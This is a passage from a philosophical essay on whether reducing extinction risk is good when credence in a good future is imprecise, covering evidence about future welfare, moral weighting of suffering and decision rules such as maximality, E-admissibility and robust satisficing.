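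Another worry is that kindness will not last, because evolution or economic competition will favour agents who care only about their own power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer with an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that competition rewards patience rather than selfishness, because someone who wants to do good in the distant future has as much reason as anyone to survive and gather resources now. The writer Brian Tomasik thinks this reasoning is valid, but points out that humane values have only mild control over the world today and sees little reason to expect them to have much more later.

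As historical evidence, Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite surveys and studies of people's day-to-day feelings, in which most people are fairly content and feel positive emotions more often than negative ones. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. They caution that people can think a life worth living even when it contains more bad than good, and that the misery of the worst off might be intense enough to outweigh the happiness of the majority.

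Many conditions of human life have improved, but happiness may not have. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, mentions the General Social Survey, which has found little change in Americans' happiness since 1972 apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. The period of rapid material progress is also short. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that extrapolating from it means using 200 years of industrial history to judge what may be 500 million years on Earth.

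People's moral concern seems to have widened too. Kruus cites the philosopher Peter Singer's view that the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take into account, has grown from the tribe to all of humanity. Slavery is no longer respectable, and even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons not to expect too much from this record. People today got their values from recent history, so that history naturally looks like progress to them. The causes may also have been temporary. For instance, liberal values may suit industrial economies that need human labour, and such economies may not last. Lastly, much past progress happened because the victims of injustice protested, went on strike and built movements. Animals such as chickens can't do this,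 and people might design digital minds never to complain.

Growing wealth is another possible reason for optimism, because people who have everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on helping others. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, checks this against the behaviour of billionaires, who have around $16 trillion between them. At a 5% return, they earn $800 billion a year, and they give away roughly $50 billion, or 6% of that return. He takes this as weak evidence that even vast wealth would not greatly increase the share that goes to altruism.

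### Reasons for doubt

Humans are a small minority of the animals on Earth. For every person, Brauner and Grosse-Holz count three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. They report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where conditions probably make their lives not worth living. Most small wild animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon and painfully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average welfare of wild animals is very unclear but potentially negative.

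Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the suffering animal farming directly causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. If so, rising human wellbeing, the best-known trend in favour of a good future, may not be an overall improvement once animals are counted.

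The answer therefore depends heavily on how much animals should count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a civilisation like today's spreading through space and taking animals with it. The result is positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number. A person, with about 86 billion neurons, counts 860,000 times as much as an insect with 100,000 on the first weighting, but only about 930 times as much on the second. Nobody knows whether either weighting is right, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that changing some of their other assumptions could reverse the result again.

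All this evidence concerns the present, and the ratio of animals to humans may well fall. Meat substitutes could make animal farming uneconomic, and humans might settle other planets without taking wild animals along. On Earth, humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitats. Someone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives should count that as a benefit. This belief can therefore count in favour of human survival if people stay on Earth, and against it if they take wildlife into space.

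There may one day be far more digital minds than animals. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, since a single mistake can end an animal's chance of reproducing. But that pressure doesn't apply to designed minds, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz find it unclear whether such minds would be happy or miserable by default. Forethought considers a future in which people own digital minds and do as they like with them, as they do with software today. Anthis asks more generally whether the beings who can suffer will have the power to protect themselves. Today most humans have some of that power and animals have almost none, but there is no track record for digital minds.

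The most extreme possibility is suffering on an astronomical scale. Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, has mixed feelings about preventing extinction because settling space might multiply suffering enormously. Anthis lists several ways this could happen, such as an agent threatening to torture simulated copies of a rival, or someone creating suffering minds for revenge or entertainment. Anthis also gives the replies that agents might commit themselves in advance to ignoring threats, and that a threat that works need not be carried out. The evidence here is speculation about the motives of beings who don't yet exist. Still, an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is bad enough. In the formula, it would barely lower *q*, the credence that the future is good, but it could greatly increase *B*, the average badness of the bad futures.

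Bad values might also become permanent. Moral progress depends on later generations being able to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and Anthis says longer lifespans, rapid expansion into space and advanced AI could prevent this. Forethought adds that the first settlers may take nearly all the resources humanity can ever reach, so their mistakes could last. Good values could become permanent in the same way. If values do become fixed, the state of the world at that time would be unusually informative about everything afterwards, and one would need to forecast only that far.

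Even someone who is optimistic about humanity in general should be less optimistic about the futures that preventing extinction makes possible. MacAskill argues that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated, poorly directed or vulnerable in the long run, so its future is likely to be worse, perhaps much worse.

Finally, people may judge all this evidence too favourably. Anthis suspects that longtermists lean towards optimism, because extreme suffering is unpleasant to think about and nobody wants humanity's legacy to be a tragedy. He concedes that groups where gloom is fashionable could be biased the other way. It is also hard to tell whether giving suffering extra weight is a mistake, since suffering might be worse than happiness is good. Nobody has measured the bias in this case, so it is difficult to correct for. It seems a better reason to extend the range downwards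 than to shift the whole range by a definite amount.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

Kruus gathers evidence from many fields that forecasts deteriorate quickly. The International Monetary Fund's main economic forecast covers only the next two years. In a 2020 study by Bernard, forecasts of long-term outcomes became poor once they spanned ten years. In 2007, Granger and Jeon found that long-range quantitative forecasting was extremely difficult even 30 years ahead, because trends break. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has low confidence in many of its projections for 2100, although these rely more on well-understood physics than any forecast about society could.

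Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record at predicting world events. Their forecasts a year in advance have about twice the error of those they make just before the outcome is known. Kruus infers that their forecasts would become no better than chance at some point within a century ahead. That is a plausible guess, but nobody has yet measured their accuracy over such long periods.

He also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends on new knowledge, which nobody can predict, because predicting an idea in detail would mean already having it. This seems to rule out detailed predictions of future science and politics, but it doesn't obviously rule out broader ones. For example, a doctor can expect medicine to improve without being able to name the next drug.

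A wide range seems a more natural response to poor accuracy than a return to some default, because we have no record or symmetry to supply the default. Forecasters often fall back on a default when they have many past cases to count. Someone who has to say whether it will rain in London in forty days can't learn much from today's weather map, but she can look up how often it has rained at that time of year. Nobody has a similar record of how civilisations turn out over a million years. Anthis suggests that weak evidence may be a reason to pull one's estimate towards a prior, meaning the credence one would have before considering that evidence, but finds it unclear what the prior should be. Kruus proposes a credence of exactly one half, which requires a symmetry that the reasons above don't have.

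A simple model shows how wide the range might be. Let *p* be the probability that whatever has improved life so far will also govern the far future, *t* the probability that the future is good if it does, and *u* the probability that the future is good if it doesn't. Then

***q* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*u***

Suppose that *p* is 0.1, *t* is 0.8, and *u* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 because there is so little to go on. Then *q* runs from 0.35 to 0.71, close to the range of 0.4 to 0.7 in the standard case. If *t* is 1, so that continued progress guarantees a good future, the range shifts only slightly, to between 0.37 and 0.73. These inputs are only illustrative, but in general, better evidence that life has improved makes little difference if the causes of the improvement are unlikely to last. With *t* at 1, the bottom of the range rises above one half only if *p* is more than 2/7, or about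 29%, which is a lot of confidence to place in a trend a few centuries old.

An optimist could instead use the argument about preferences to support a higher *u*. If agents tend to produce what they want, and rarely want suffering, then a good future is fairly likely even after every present trend has ended. Forecasting records neither refute nor support that argument, and people have often made confident mistakes about human nature.

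### How moral assumptions move the break-even credence

Two people can agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether survival is good. Suppose the good future contains as much happiness as the bad future contains suffering, and suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness. Then *B* = *wG*, and the break-even credence is *w*/(1 + *w*).

| Weight of suffering (*w*) | Break-even credence | Survival when *q* runs from 0.4 to 0.7 |
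|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.33 | good on every probability function |
| 1 | 0.5 | good on some, bad on others |
| 3 | 0.75 | bad on every probability function |
| 4 | 0.8 | bad on every probability function |
| 10 | 0.91 | bad on every probability function |

The last two weights are not extreme. In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. He does not conclude that survival is bad, partly because he expects the creation of bad things to be less common than missed chances to create good ones. But anyone who adopts these weights and still treats the good and bad futures as mirror images needs a credence of at least 0.8 that the future is good to favor survival if the weight is 4, and at least 0.91 if it is 10.

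The weight also affects which futures are good. Suppose 80% of experience in a future is happy and 20% is suffering, all of equal intensity. That future is good at a weight of 1, has zero value at a weight of 4, and is worse than nothing at a weight of 10. So a person who decides that suffering matters more should raise her break-even credence and also lower *q*, because some mixed futures she had considered good will now be bad. Reading down the table with *q* fixed therefore understates how much the weight matters.

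Population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes, can make an even bigger difference. The total view adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level view first subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare. A future with 10^16 people, each with a lifetime welfare of 10 units, is worth 10^17 units on the total view. If the critical level is 12, every life falls 2 units short and the same future is worth −2 × 10^16 units, although everyone in it is glad to be alive. Forethought gives the example of happy but very short-lived digital beings, whose existence might be bad overall on such a view.

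Some people think that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not good. On this view, *G* is zero and the break-even credence is 1, so the long-term future can never provide a reason to prevent extinction. Others think that creating people is neither good nor bad, however their lives go. The term for the long-term future is then zero, and only people who exist anyway count. As *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out, extinction would still cause the premature deaths of everyone alive, who numbered 7.6 billion when the paper was written.

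Other values favour survival. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses theorists who hold that humanity's existence has value in itself, beyond the welfare of the people in it. If this adds an amount *h* to every future in which humanity survives, the break-even credence falls to (*B* − *h*)/(*G* + *B*). In the standard case, where *G* and *B* both equal *V*, an *h* of 0.2*V* lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4. Survival is then better than extinction at every credence in the range except 0.4, where the two are equally good. But 0.2*V* is a fifth of the value of a good future, so humanity's existence would need to be extraordinarily valuable in itself.

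The break-even credence also depends on what would happen without humans. The standard case gives extinction a value of zero, as if the universe would then stay empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that another species might eventually evolve a civilisation on Earth, or that extraterrestrials might settle the space humans would have used. They expect such beings to share fewer of our values. If extinction led on average to an outcome worth −0.2*V*, the break-even credence would again be 0.4. But if other civilisations would do well, extinction would have a positive value and the break-even credence would rise, reaching 0.7 if that value were 0.4*V*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the possibility of other civilisations should encourage pessimists about humanity to reduce extinction risk more than it discourages optimists, but they admit they are guessing whether others would be more or less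 compassionate than humans.

### Does moral uncertainty belong in the representor?

Few people are certain how much suffering should count. One response is to include every moral view they take seriously in the representor, by pairing probability functions with value functions as Greaves and MacAskill do. Indeterminacy then arises much more easily. Suppose someone has a precise credence of 0.7 that the future is good, but thinks that *w* could be 1 or 4. Survival is then worth 0.4*V* on one view and −0.5*V* on the other, so her comparison is indeterminate even though her credence is precise.

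One could object that this misuses the representor, which should describe beliefs about the world, not what someone cares about. If there are no moral facts, perhaps her values are her own and she should act on them. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz take the relevant values to be those a person would hold after ideal reflection, and MacAskill says much the same about people who reject moral facts. Someone can be quite unsure what those values would be.

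Another response is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by giving each view a probability and taking the average. But moral views don't come with a common unit. Suppose she gives equal credence to *w* = 1 and *w* = 4. If she assumes that both views agree on how good the good future is, and sets *G* at 1, then *B* averages 2.5 and survival is worth 0.7 − (0.3 × 2.5), or −0.05. If she assumes instead that they agree on how bad the bad future is, and sets *B* at 1, then *G* averages 0.625 and survival is worth (0.7 × 0.625) − 0.3, or about +0.14. The same credences therefore make survival bad on the first assumption and good on the second.

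Averaging therefore needs an assumption about how to compare the two views, and neither view includes one. A person who can defend such an assumption does not need to include moral uncertainty in her representor, but anyone else who leaves it out only conceals the problem. Those who include it should limit it to the moral views they take seriously, because every conclusion would be indeterminate if any conceivable view could block it.

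Moral uncertainty may not be entirely separable from factual uncertainty. Anthis doubts that value has a natural unit, and so chooses units that make one unit of happiness exactly as good as one unit of suffering is bad. The claim that suffering matters more then becomes the claim that the world contains more units of it. Whether a disagreement appears in *q*, *G* or *B* therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

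### Who thinks the range is wide enough?

If good and bad futures weigh the same, the break-even credence is 0.5, so someone whose credences centre on 0.55 needs a range that extends below 0.5 to include it. If she gives suffering a weight of 4, the break-even credence rises to 0.8, and survival is bad on every probability function unless her range extends above that. A range as wide as 0.3 to 0.9 includes the break-even credence for any weight between about 0.43 and 9.

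Surveys could show whether informed people's credences are spread this widely. In surveys, AI researchers have said that advanced AI is more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but an outcome that is good for humans could still be terrible for other minds. The published estimates mostly come from individuals, and Anthis would like 5 to 30 people who have studied the arguments to give theirs as ranges or probability distributions.

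Anthis lists six arguments for a positive future, six for a negative one and eleven that could go either way. He gave each a score and combined the scores by several methods. The total comes out highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often each result appears as the method changes, not how likely the future is to be good or bad, and Anthis warns readers to treat all such estimates with great caution. Because one person's judgements can produce either sign depending on how he combines them, they hardly support a narrow range of credences that the future is good.

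Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic. They find that settling space has positive expected value on a majority of welfare-focused views, though not an overwhelming one. They are more confident that preventing extinction is good than that settling space is, partly because the same efforts prevent smaller catastrophes, a benefit they put at about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. Anthis objects that they left out many relevant arguments, and Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied with reasons why the expected value of preventing extinction could be negative.

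MacAskill's estimate is also positive, but low. He once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he raised this to nearly 10% and then settled on 5 to 10%. The Forethought essays mostly ask how to make good futures better, and the forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that one of their models multiplies factors between zero and one, so it cannot represent futures with negative value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse tells a reader who expects a neutral future that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because they consider them very unlikely.

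Such futures could easily change the sign of the estimate. If, before counting them, the future's expected value is 5 to 10% of the best feasible future's value, then a 5 to 9% chance of a future as bad as the best is good would reduce it to zero. If suffering counts 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, and the bad future contains as much suffering as the best one contains happiness, a 0.5 to 2.4% chance is enough. The argument that hardly anyone will want to create suffering is a good reason to think the chance is small, but it is much harder to see how it could show that the chance is below 1%, especially since the suffering could be a side effect.

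Greaves and MacAskill deny that imprecision undermines longtermism, but their argument depends on the assumption that future lives are good on average. Nick Beckstead, an early defender of longtermism, also tended to think the future's expected value was positive. But he called this "an open question" in a 2013 passage that Anthis quotes, and asked for stronger arguments in either direction. Later arguments have not settled the question. With equal weights, a range that reaches below one half still seems reasonable, and anyone who rejects it needs some reason to trust either present trends or future agents for millions of years.

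## What does each decision rule recommend?

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with imprecise credences. The rules all amount to maximising expected value when the range shrinks to a single number, but their recommendations differ greatly in the standard case, where the credence in a good future runs from 0.4 to 0.7.

Let R be the act of reducing extinction risk, and N doing nothing. Values below are gains over N, in units of *dV* (the reduction in risk times the size of the future). N is therefore worth 0 on every probability function, and R is worth 2*q* − 1, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.4 as before.

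### Two options

| Rule | When an option is permissible | Verdict on R and N |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No single alternative has a higher expected value on every function | Both permissible |
| E-admissibility | It is best, or ties for best, on at least one function | Both permissible |
| Interval dominance | Its highest expected value is no lower than the lowest expected value of any alternative | Both permissible |
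| Gamma-maximin | Its lowest expected value is at least as high as that of any alternative | N required |
| Gamma-maximax | Its highest expected value is at least as high as that of any alternative | R required |
| Hurwicz rule | A weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values is at least as high as that of any alternative | R required if the weight on the highest is above 1/3 |
| Restrictive criterion | No alternative has a higher expected value on any function | Both impermissible |
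| Supervaluational criterion | Determinately permissible if best on every function, determinately impermissible if best on none, otherwise indeterminate | Indeterminate for both |

Greaves calls maximality the "liberal" criterion, but Mogensen uses "the liberal rule" for E-admissibility. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, follow his usage and call the restrictive criterion "Conservative". This difference in naming doesn't matter when R and N are the only options, because maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two (Troffaes 2018, *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*).

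The Hurwicz rule gives a weight *a* to an option's highest expected value and 1 − *a* to its lowest. R then scores 0.4*a* − 0.2(1 − *a*), or 0.6*a* − 0.2, which is more than N's score of zero if *a* is above one third. The rule becomes Gamma-maximin when *a* is 0 and Gamma-maximax when *a* is 1. The size of the future does not affect the threshold of one third, because it multiplies the best and worst cases equally. The weight *a* measures how far a person is willing to be guided by the hopeful end of her range, and the evidence about the future does not determine it.

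Interval dominance is very lenient. Suppose a badly run version of R achieves everything R does but wastes resources worth 0.05. It is worse than R on every function, so maximality forbids it. But interval dominance permits it, because its expected values run from −0.25 to 0.35, which overlaps with R's range of −0.2 to 0.4. The two ranges don't show that the two options' values rise and fall together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that lower and upper values leave out this kind of information.

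The supervaluational criterion is named after a theory of vague language, in which a vague statement is determinately true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. The version in the table corrects what seems to be a slip in Greaves's manuscript. Greaves defines an act as determinately permissible if no other act has a higher expected value on *all* functions, which is the same as the liberal criterion. R and N would then both be determinately permissible. But Greaves then says that in such cases it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible, which makes sense only if "all" should be "any".

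Versions of maximality also differ slightly in how they treat ties. If the range ran from exactly 0.5 to 0.7, R would equal N at 0.5 and beat it everywhere else. Mogensen's version would still permit N, because R is not better on every function. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) counts an option as better if it is at least as good on every function and better on at least one, so its version would forbid N. This second version seems preferable, since no function in the representor favours N.

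### The discomfort of such choices

People who have to choose in a state of complex cluelessness often feel a deep unease. Greaves tests her three criteria by asking which of them would make that unease reasonable.

On the liberal criterion, R and N are both permissible, so the agent has to pick one arbitrarily. But people routinely pick between equally good options without distress. Greaves concludes that the liberal criterion makes cluelessness look like an ordinary tie, and that cluelessness must involve something more.

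On the restrictive criterion, both R and N are wrong, so the choice is a moral dilemma. In the usual examples of moral dilemmas, every option involves something abhorrent, such as killing an innocent person, but neither R nor N need involve anything like that. And if all the options are equally forbidden and there is no further guidance, the agent may as well pick arbitrarily here too.

Greaves thinks the supervaluational criterion does better. An agent wants to do what is permissible, but there is no fact about which option that is. She can't justify tossing a coin by saying that R and N have the same status, because "indeterminate" isn't a moral status alongside permitted, required and forbidden. In the standard case, one option is required and the other is forbidden at every value of *q* except one half, so the agent can be almost sure that one of them is wrong even though there is no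 fact about which.

This argument may misrepresent maximality. The rule permits both R and N, but it doesn't treat them as equally good. Mogensen counts two options as equally good only if their expected values are equal on every function, and R and N have equal expected values on just one. At the top of the range, N's expected value is 0.4 lower than R's, and at the bottom, R's is 0.2 lower than N's. These differences seem a good enough reason to be uneasy about either choice, even if both are permissible.

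Greaves offers this explanation tentatively. She cites the philosopher Williams, who denies that knowing that one's act is indeterminately permissible is enough to produce the feeling, and she allows that the feeling may have a different explanation. Even if the supervaluational criterion does explain the feeling, that is only a limited reason to accept it as a decision rule. Someone who accepts it still has to choose between R and N, and the criterion doesn't help her choose.

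People can use these rules without believing that only consequences matter. Greaves mentions Samuel Scheffler's theory, which lets people give extra weight to their own projects. Once someone has decided how much weight to give her projects, she can value outcomes and apply any of the rules. For example, if R would require her to give up something she values at 0.05, its value falls by 0.05 on every function. The break-even credence rises from 0.5 to 0.525, and the comparison is as indeterminate as before.

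### Four options

Doing nothing is rarely the only alternative to reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose there are two more.

S makes bad futures less likely without changing the chance of survival. It helps only if the future would otherwise be bad, so it is worth less the higher *q* is. Let its value be 0.3(1 − *q*). Turning a bad future into a good one is worth 2*V*, so S needs only a 0.15*d* chance of doing that, ignoring the chance that humanity dies out anyway. M is a benefit, perhaps to people alive today, that is worth 0.1 on every function. It is modest only relative to *dV*. If *dV* is worth a million lives, as in the earlier example with 10^14 future people, M is worth 100,000 lives.

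| Option | Value at *q* = 0.4 | Value at *q* = 0.7 | Best when | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (reduce the risk) | −0.20 | 0.40 | *q* is above 0.565 | permissible | permissible |
| S (make bad futures less likely) | 0.18 | 0.09 | *q* is below 0.565 | permissible | permissible |
| M (modest sure benefit) | 0.10 | 0.10 | never | permissible | impermissible |
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | never | impermissible | impermissible |

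R and S are equally good when 2*q* − 1 = 0.3(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1.3/2.3, or about 0.565. Both are then worth about 0.13, and at every other value of *q* one of them is worth more. M is worth 0.1, so it is never the best option, and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits M because neither R nor S beats it across the whole range. S is better than M only when *q* is below two thirds, and R is better than M only when *q* is above 0.55.

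N is no longer permissible under either rule, because S and M are each better than doing nothing on every function. So not knowing whether survival would be good does not justify doing nothing if something else is sure to help. But such an option is hard to find. M has the same value on every function only because the example sets its long-term effects to zero, and Greaves's discussion of bednets was meant to show that real benefits to people alive today may not be so simple.

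Gamma-maximin selects M, whose lowest value is 0.10, just above S's 0.09. Gamma-maximax selects R. The Hurwicz rule selects M if *a* is below 1/9, S if it is between 1/9 and about 0.57, and R if it is higher. The restrictive criterion forbids all four options. On the corrected supervaluational criterion, M and N are determinately impermissible, and the status of R and S is indeterminate. M also confirms that the printed criterion contains a mistake. The printed wording makes M determinately permissible, because no single alternative beats it on all functions, but also determinately impermissible, because on each function some alternative beats it.

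Options like M also occur in other examples, but only when the numbers are right. Given the values of R and S here, M must be worth between 0.09 and about 0.13 to be permissible but never best. Below that range, S would beat it on every function, and above it, M would be the best option for some middle values of *q*. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. At every probability in the range, at least one of the last two bets has a higher expected value than 2.35, so the safe bet is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither of them beats it across the whole range, and Gamma-maximin selects it from a list of six options.

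Troffaes also proves that every option that Gamma-maximax selects is E-admissible, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Gamma-maximin always selects a maximal option too, but the example of M and the safe bet shows that this option may not be E-admissible.

### Gains and totals

Some of these verdicts depend on measuring each option by its gain over doing nothing. The total expected value of the future is also uncertain. If one does nothing, it is (1 − *r*)(2*q* − 1)*V*, where *r* is the probability of extinction. Unless extinction is almost certain, raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.7 changes this total far more than any single act could.

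If we add this amount to all four options, each has its lowest total at *q* = 0.4, where S has the highest total of the four. Gamma-maximin then recommends S instead of M, although it still ranks N above R when those are the only two options. The Hurwicz rule becomes equivalent to acting on the single credence 0.4 + 0.3*a*. Interval dominance no longer excludes any option, including N, because the four ranges overlap almost completely.

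Maximality and E-admissibility recommend the same options whether one writes down gains or totals. Both rules compare the options on one function at a time, and adding the same amount to every option on a given function doesn't change the differences between them. This seems a considerable advantage, because it is hard to see why the right choice between M and S should depend on which of the two one writes down.

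Gamma-maximin is also odd when it does use gains, because it evaluates R and S at different values of *q*. It uses *q* = 0.4 for R and *q* = 0.7 for S, where each does worst. An agent who follows it is pessimistic about the future when she considers R and optimistic when she considers S, so the comparison doesn't correspond to any single view of the future that she regards as possible.

### Ellsberg's urn and the appeal of caution

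Still, many people choose cautiously when they don't know the probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, which Mogensen discusses, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People first choose between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. Then they choose between a bet that pays if the ball is either red or yellow and one that pays if it is either black or yellow. Many prefer red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow.

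Preferring red to black means thinking that fewer than a third of the balls are black, while preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means thinking that more than a third are, so no single credence supports both preferences. Gamma-maximin requires both, because it picks the bet whose lowest possible chance of winning is highest. That chance is one third for red against zero for black, and two thirds for black or yellow against one third for red or yellow.

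Mogensen thinks the urn favours maximality over E-admissibility because only maximality permits this pattern, but this seems to be a mistake. Each choice is between two options, and he says that the rules agree in such cases. Picking red is E-admissible because it is the better bet if few balls are black, and picking black or yellow is E-admissible because it is the better bet if many are. His argument would work if a single function had to support both choices, but E-admissibility, as he defines it, doesn't require this.

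Even if caution about unknown chances is reasonable, it doesn't follow that everyone must be cautious, let alone as cautious as Gamma-maximin requires. Troffaes compares the rule to playing against an opponent who chooses the probabilities to hurt you. If someone's credence in a good future ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, R would be worth between −0.02 and 0.98, and Gamma-maximin would still require her to do nothing. Gamma-maximax is no better, since with a range of 0.01 to 0.51 it would require R for a possible gain of 0.02, despite a possible loss of 0.98. Mogensen thinks rationality may allow extreme pessimism but surely does not demand it, and the same could be said of extreme optimism.

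Maximality is attractive because it permits both R and N when R is better on some functions and worse on others. In that case, nothing the agent believes or values ranks one above the other. Mogensen quotes Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's remark that the rule "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". Gamma-maximin and the Hurwicz rule rank the options anyway, by adding an attitude to uncertainty that the agent may not have. Kollin and colleagues add that if neither R nor N is better overall, a rule that forbids one of them makes permissibility depend on something other than which option is better. They think this is uncalled for if only consequences matter.

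### How the menu matters

Under maximality, adding an option can change whether the existing ones are permissible. R and N are both permissible when they are the only options, but when M is added, N becomes impermissible while R stays permissible. This violates a condition that economists call expansion consistency. Mogensen notes that maximality still satisfies another condition, that the comparison between two options never depends on which others are available. N becomes impermissible because M is better on every function, which seems a good reason.

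E-admissibility violates both conditions. M is permissible if S is the only alternative, because M is better than S when *q* is above two thirds. M is also permissible if R is the only alternative, because M is better than R when *q* is below 0.55. But when R and S are both available, E-admissibility forbids M, even though neither is better than M on every function. Someone who chooses M can fairly ask which option she should have chosen instead, but that depends on *q*, which she doesn't know.

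A good reply is that M cannot be the right choice on any view she takes seriously, because she could have done better whatever the value of *q*. Mogensen admits that this counts against maximality. The only defence of M is that it limits how far she can fall short of the best option. M is 0.08 worse than the best option at *q* = 0.4 and 0.30 worse at *q* = 0.7. The largest shortfall is 0.31 for S and 0.38 for R. M is therefore the best choice if she wants to keep the largest possible shortfall small, but only by 0.01. It would lose this advantage if she could divide her effort between R and S.

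The disagreement about M doesn't affect the comparison between R and N. It matters when someone has many causes to choose from, as in Mogensen's comparison of charities, because even if a cause isn't the best under any credence in the range, there may be no single alternative that is better under all of them.

### Does one function have too much power?

Lewis complains that a single function that ranks two options differently from the rest can leave the comparison indeterminate. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar complaint about most of these rules. With a range of 0.49 to 0.99, maximality and E-admissibility would both permit N, although R would be better on nearly every function. Gamma-maximin and the Hurwicz rule also depend on at most two functions for each option, the ones on which it does best and worst. Under the restrictive criterion, any single function can rule out an act, so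 every climate policy a government is considering might be forbidden.

The forum post *A note against the maximality rule* makes the same complaint with an example about AI. In it, someone's credence that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Maximality permits her to support a pause, oppose one or do neither. According to the post, the rule ignores everything between the two endpoints, so it would permit the same options even if she thought it would take stronger evidence to make her doubt the benefits of a pause than to convince her of them.

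The post is right that checking the endpoints is enough for maximality here. The value of each of the four options in the table is linear in *q*, so an option that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it everywhere in between. E-admissibility can also depend on values of *q* inside the range. If M were worth 0.15, it would be the best option for *q* between 0.5 and 0.575, although S is better at one end of the range and R at the other.

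A small benefit to people now alive would settle the choice at exactly even odds but not under maximality, so the post is wrong to suggest that the two leave the agent in the same position. The post also suggests recasting maximality as a principle of caution, on which one takes an action only if its worst plausible case is better than the best plausible case for every alternative. That would be interval dominance, which cannot even rule out the wasteful version of R.

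Defenders of maximality could answer that it is permissive because anyone's knowledge is so limited. This is convincing if the credence functions that give a good future a probability below one half are serious possibilities, but less so if they lie at the vague edge of the range. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* concludes that maximality leaves out some of what can justify a choice, even if one considers only outcomes. A rule that corrected this would have to count or weigh the functions.

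### Robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad examine a rule that does so. It comes from engineers and policy analysts who study "deep uncertainty", where the evidence is too poor to support precise probabilities. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend robust satisficing, which means asking what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

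In one application, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They built a computer model of an economy, ran it with 1,611 plausible sets of parameter values, and measured how far each policy fell short of the best one in each run. They found that the combination could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences varied and new technologies became much cheaper or better understood as more people used them.

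Mogensen and Thorstad adapt the idea to imprecise credences. An option's score is the share of functions in the representor on which its expected value reaches some threshold, and one chooses the option with the highest score. They compare this to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, is more like an election in which each person votes for one candidate, because each function counts only toward the option with the highest expected value on that function.

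The domain criterion has a weakness familiar from voting, which is that similar options can split their support. If we count all values of *q* from 0.4 to 0.7 equally, S is best on 55% of them and R on 45%, so S wins. Now suppose S comes in two slightly different versions, each best on about half of S's share. R then wins with 45%, although it is no better than before. Robust satisficing avoids this problem as long as the threshold doesn't depend on which options are available, because both versions of S can meet the threshold on the same function. For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad reject the analysts' usual practice of defining "good enough" by how far an option falls short of the best one available.

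They don't say what the threshold should be, and in the four-option case the recommendation depends almost entirely on it. The table gives the share of the range on which each option is good enough, again weighting all values of *q* equally.

| Smallest gain that is good enough | R | S | M | N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | S, M or N |
| 0.10 | 50% | 89% | 100% | 0% | M |
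| 0.12 | 47% | 67% | 0% | 0% | S |
| 0.15 | 42% | 33% | 0% | 0% | R |

With a threshold of zero, one could still rule out N because M is better on every function, and Mogensen and Thorstad allow such extra conditions. But small changes to the threshold change the recommended option from M to S to R. If R and N are the only options, the rule recommends N when a gain of zero meets the threshold, and R when the threshold is even slightly above zero. The choice still depends on the threshold if the rule uses the total value of the future instead of gains. R then does slightly better than N if the threshold is positive, and slightly worse if it is negative.

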